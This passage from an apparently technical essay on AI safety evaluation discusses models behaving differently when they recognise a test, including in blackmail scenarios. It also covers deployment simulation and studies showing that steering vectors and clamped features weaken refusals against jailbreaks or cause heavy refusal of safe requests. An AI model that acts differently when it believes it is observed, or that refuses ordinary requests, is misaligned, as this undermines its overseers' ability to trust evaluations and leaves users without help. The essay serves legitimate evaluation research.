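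Reading activations doesn't create off-distribution states, so it avoids the problems with steering. But the score includes the causal claim that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choice, and a judge can't confirm this just by seeing that the two occurred together. A model might recognise a test but refuse to blackmail anyone for unrelated reasons.

cheema makes a different objection. The system card leaves the prevalence of awareness unclear, through confusing wording and incomplete results, and gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. The second omission matters more for anyone who wants to know how Mythos 5.2 behaves in use. Suppose that an audit finds misbehaviour in 2 of 100 transcripts, and that awareness shaped a choice in 43 of the others. If awareness never prevented misbehaviour, the rate without it would still be 2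 per cent. If it prevented misbehaviour in all 43, the rate would be 45 per cent. Nobody should expect the upper figure, but prevalence alone doesn't exclude it.

An audit could narrow this range by running the same scenarios with the model's awareness of being tested raised and lowered, through both prompts and steering, and reporting how much the behaviour changes in each case. Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A model that is highly aware of being tested can still meet that aim, so checking whether it does requires measuring how much that awareness changes its behaviour.

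### Real conversations as a test

Observing a model in ordinary use gives the most direct evidence of how it behaves there. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes a way to get some of this evidence before a release. Researchers give the new model real, anonymised conversations instead of invented scenarios and look at how it responds. In tests with GPT-5 models, the method predicted error trends correctly 92 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

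Simulating deployment avoids several weaknesses of invented tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that test suites cover too few uses and that their prompts are a deliberately skewed sample of what users send. Real conversations also contain fewer signs of a test, so auditors have less need to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. They could check this without intervening on the model, by comparing the internal measures of evaluation awareness on simulated and real conversations. If the readings were the same, the model probably wouldn't be treating the simulation as a test.

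The method's main limit is rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, researchers would need about 600,000 messages for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A model might attempt blackmail far less often than that, if only because few conversations offer the opportunity. OpenAI therefore keeps traditional evaluations for rare and extreme situations, where models most easily recognise a test.

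OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines static evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. It groups deployment simulation with monitoring. Outside auditors have less data because developers hold the private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public chat data could be used instead.

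For rare, high-stakes behaviour, neither steering nor simulated conversations can replace a realistic test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says that even a perfect understanding of contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about real-world behaviour. Anthropic wanted to see the model acting as it ordinarily does in a fully realistic scenario that represents the highest-stakes settings in which people will use it. A steered run can help auditors decide which scenarios to build first. If steering produces blackmail and steering with nineteen unrelated vectors doesn't, a more realistic version of that scenario is worth building. The unmodified model's behaviour in it can then confirm or contradict the steered result.

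## Steering and clamping in deployed models

An auditor steers a model to learn about the unsteered model. If a developer builds steering into a product, people use the steered model, so it matters less that no ordinary prompt produces its internal states. If a vector reliably made a model more polite through a hidden pathway, without side effects, the developer would have little reason to object to the pathway.

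It is hard for a developer to know that the effect is reliable in every context. Training has shaped the model's usual computation on a vast range of text, so there is some reason to expect that computation to generalise. But training hasn't shaped the effects of a hidden pathway in the same way, so the developer can only test them, and any finite set of tests can miss a dormant change in behaviour.

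Tests of the unsteered model don't establish how the steered model will behave. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured how often attempts to trick models into giving harmful answers succeeded. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 1.5 per cent without steering and 12.5 per cent with it. A safety report on the unsteered model would therefore have understated the steered model's rate by a factor of about eight.

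### Vectors that weaken refusals by accident

The vectors in that study targeted corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness, not refusal. The table gives the average success rate over the three behaviours and seven attack scenarios, including one with the plain harmful request.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
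| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

One possible explanation is that the vectors overlap with the direction that models use to refuse. Li and Kasneci's *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between a vector and this direction predicts how much safety is lost. But removing the refusal direction from the vectors restored only part of the lost safety (fourth column).

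Li and Kasneci therefore searched for a better direction r to remove. They subtracted the steering vector's component along r and rescaled the result to the original length. They chose r to restore refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, while keeping the model's output on prompts about the intended behaviour close to its output under the original vector. On average, the corrected vectors had between 88 and 113 per cent of the original vectors' intended effect, depending on the model. Models steered with them also resisted three kinds of attack that the search had not used. Much of the loss of safety could thus be separated from the intended effect, at least for these behaviours and attacks.

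*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov et al., 2025) found that steering with random vectors, which target no particular concept, raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to between 2 and 27 per cent, depending on the model. Because compliance started at zero, any disturbance to refusal could only raise it. A vector that changed the answer to one request usually didn't change the answer to another, so overlap with a single refusal direction probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Random vectors may be weak controls in an audit, but a product that gave harmful answers to even a few per cent of such requests would have a serious fault.

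*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering vectors meant for benign purposes, such as making a model answer in the JSON data format, also weakened refusals in Llama and Gemma models. The steering made the opening words of a refusal less likely and moved the models' internal representations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, show how a developer could miss this. They steered models with up to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then made three checks:

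1. Does the model remain fluent and able to do unrelated tasks?
2. Does it still refuse requests that are really harmful?
3. Does it still refuse them when the prompt includes an attempt to bypass its safeguards?

The steered models largely passed the first two checks and failed the third, even when the steering method was designed to preserve refusals. A second experiment had the same pattern. Steering made models follow information in the prompt when it contradicted what they had learned in training. They still answered well without such information, but irrelevant or misleading text influenced them more.

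### The cost of a clamped refusal feature

Clamping can also damage abilities that have no obvious connection to the feature. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) held one refusal feature at a high value in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

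| Method | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 55.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 42.7% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 32.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 29.4% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

At 12, the MMLU score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions. The researchers found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so excessive caution doesn't directly explain the loss. The model had begun to choose option C far more often than the others. The researchers had also added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back, so that error wasn't the cause.

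Clamping a feature for philosophy could reduce accuracy even more than clamping one for refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature at 2.5 raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.8 to 80.0 per cent but lowered the MMLU score from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues don't know why accuracy falls, but they suggest clamping the refusal feature only when a separate classifier finds a prompt suspicious, which would leave most harmless requests unaffected.

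The system prompt was less effective than steering against single unsafe requests, but it blocked more multi-turn attacks and barely lowered benchmark scores. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also found that interventions on interpretable features often made text less coherent and did worse than prompting. A developer should therefore compare a steered model with a prompted one as well as with the original.

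### Small costs in some models and no benefit in others

Some methods cost much less. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate an activation h inside a fixed plane instead of adding a vector to it. If p is the part of h in that plane, and b₁ and b₂ are two perpendicular directions of length one that span it, the steered activation is

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

where θ is the angle that the researcher chooses. The rotation leaves the activation's length unchanged, so it can't grow without limit as αv can. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point towards the target feature, here refusal.

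They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at 10-degree intervals around the circle. With the adaptive version, scores on six short benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of the unsteered models, except that Qwen2.5-3B's scores dropped at angles between 160 and 280 degrees. When they rotated every activation, both 3B models often wrote incoherent text, while the larger models stayed coherent throughout.

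These results support the claim that the method preserves abilities, but each benchmark had only 100 questions, so a loss of two or three points would be hard to detect. Preserving an activation's length also doesn't make it natural, because ordinary activations lie at different angles in the plane.

Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. This seems to conflict with *The Rogue Scalpel*, but such a rotation can move an activation only slightly, whereas adding a random vector can move it any distance. With 4,096 dimensions, only about 2.2 per cent of an activation's length lies in a random plane, so a single rotation moves the activation by at most about 4.4 per cent of its length.

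A method that works in one model may do nothing in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods in up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress the examples in a prompt into a vector and insert it when the model runs without those examples. Performance varied widely, and in several families the methods did not help or made results worse, even after the researchers tuned the settings.

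The third method, DoLa, changes output probabilities instead of activations. It compares the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer to favour factual answers. With the best settings found for each model, it raised accuracy on a test of truthfulness in two of ten models, left it the same in five and lowered it in three. The original study had reported results only for the first Llama family, where the gains were largest. Da Silva and colleagues attribute the failures to an assumption that the preference for the correct answer develops gradually across layers. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so the earlier layers contained little information to distinguish them.

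### Persona vectors during and after training

Persona vectors are directions for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can extract them automatically from a description of the trait. Developers can monitor a trait by measuring activations along its vector, or suppress it by subtracting the vector from them while the model runs.

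Developers can also add a trait's steering vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, which is called preventative steering. The vector supplies the trait during training, so training is less likely to build the trait into the weights. The finished model runs without any intervention, so its activations are natural by definition. But the vector has influenced the weights, so side effects are still possible.

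Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for side effects in three models. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination, with steering strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths, and text remained coherent. Safety changed much more. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark fell from 61.0 to 22.0 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 91.2 to 6.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. The hallucination score fell far less, staying at 70 per cent or above.

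That welcome side effect may largely have undone harm from the fine-tuning data. The sycophancy vector's effects were smaller and inconsistent. In Qwen2.5-14B, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 48 per cent on one benchmark, fell from 67 to 61 per cent on a second and rose from 42 to 59 per cent on a third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise. Still, a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed these changes, and one who used only the second safety benchmark would have concluded the vector made the model safer.

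### Limiting an activation to its usual range

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried a more restrained intervention. They recorded activations while three open models played 275 characters, then subtracted the average over the characters from the average for the model's ordinary assistant character. The resulting direction, v, measures how far a model is behaving as its usual self. Their method, activation capping, applies

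h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v has length one and τ is a threshold. If h · v is below τ, the formula raises it to τ. Otherwise h stays the same. Despite the name, the threshold is a minimum.

Suppose a model's activations along some direction naturally range from 2 to 8. The table compares a fixed addition, a clamp and a minimum.

| Original value | Add 3 | Hold at 10 | Raise to at least 5 |
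|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| 8 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

The addition pushes the highest value out of the range because it shifts every activation equally, including those that need no correction. The clamp at 10 always puts the activation outside the range. A clamp at 7 would keep it inside but would still erase all variation along the direction. The minimum changes only low values and never moves them out of the range. Adding a fixed vector is therefore more likely than capping to take the model outside its natural distribution.

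Capping can still create unnatural combinations of values. If it raises one value from 2 to 5, the others stay the same, though they may normally occur only with a 2. Steering along a curve fitted to natural activations would address this more directly. Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once, eight of 64 in Qwen3-32B and sixteen of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They took the thresholds from unmodified runs, but every layer after the first capped one may receive altered input.

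Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of their sample, close to the average for the assistant's own responses, so the cap may change many ordinary activations as well as rare extremes. Even so, when prompts assigned the model a harmful character, the cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Without steering, these prompts succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so at least a quarter would still succeed after a 60 per cent cut. Lu and colleagues didn't measure how natural the capped states are or test frontier or reasoning models, and they describe using such interventions in production as an open challenge.

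A usual range also depends on the context in which it was measured. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the assistant direction for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. In ordinary conversation, the model's average state was above the English threshold in English but below it in the other 30 languages, and furthest below in languages with little text online. A cap calibrated in English would therefore alter the model's default state in all 30 of those languages.

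A cap might even reduce harm, since steering towards the assistant lowered the rate of harmful assistance from 51 to 23 per cent in nine languages. But Yoo and colleagues measured where the threshold fell and did not measure how a capped model behaves. English benchmarks can't show whether a cap that is mild in English makes the model worse in Swahili.

### Testing the system that people use

Developers should test the model with the intervention on, at the same layers, token positions and strength as in the product. Results at one strength do not reliably predict results at another. Raising Phi-3 Mini's clamp from 10 to 12 lowered its MMLU score by a further 23 points, and we would expect such sudden losses from validity decay. If the intervention's strength varies in the product, the tests have to cover the whole range.

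The tests also need enough prompts to detect rare failures. If steering makes a model comply with 2 per cent of harmful requests, a test with 100 independent requests has about a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding no failures. With 300 requests, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. The requests should include deliberate attacks, since the models that Goyal and Daumé steered failed only when attacked. They should also cover every language the product supports and several safety benchmarks. If the product combines vectors, developers need to test the combination. *PERSONA* (2026), which presents a method for combining personality vectors, recommends this because some traits weaken a model's safety.

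Testing a steered model on single questions isn't enough for a chat product, because steered answers become part of the prompt for later turns and the activations stored from earlier turns remain available to attention. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) ran 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method, then compared the first three turns with the last three for fluency and for whether the steered concept was still present. A deployment test could use the same design and add harmful requests late in the conversation.

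Varying the subjects of test conversations matters as much as making them long. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns and found that models stayed close to the assistant character when discussing code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. The latest message was a good predictor of how close a model was to that character, so a hundred turns about code could miss a problem that a few emotional messages would reveal. Capping prevented harmful replies in several of the conversations where models drifted, including ones in which the unsteered model had encouraged a simulated user's isolation. However, the researchers replayed the user's original messages, whereas a real user would have reacted to the new answers, so a better test would let the simulated user respond freely.

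Developers should recompute the vector and its threshold after every update to the model, because both are specific to one set of weights. They should also rerun the tests with and without the intervention, since an update can change both what the old vector does and how safe the model is without steering. In the study by Tang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of requests after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data and to 61 per cent after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, before any steering.
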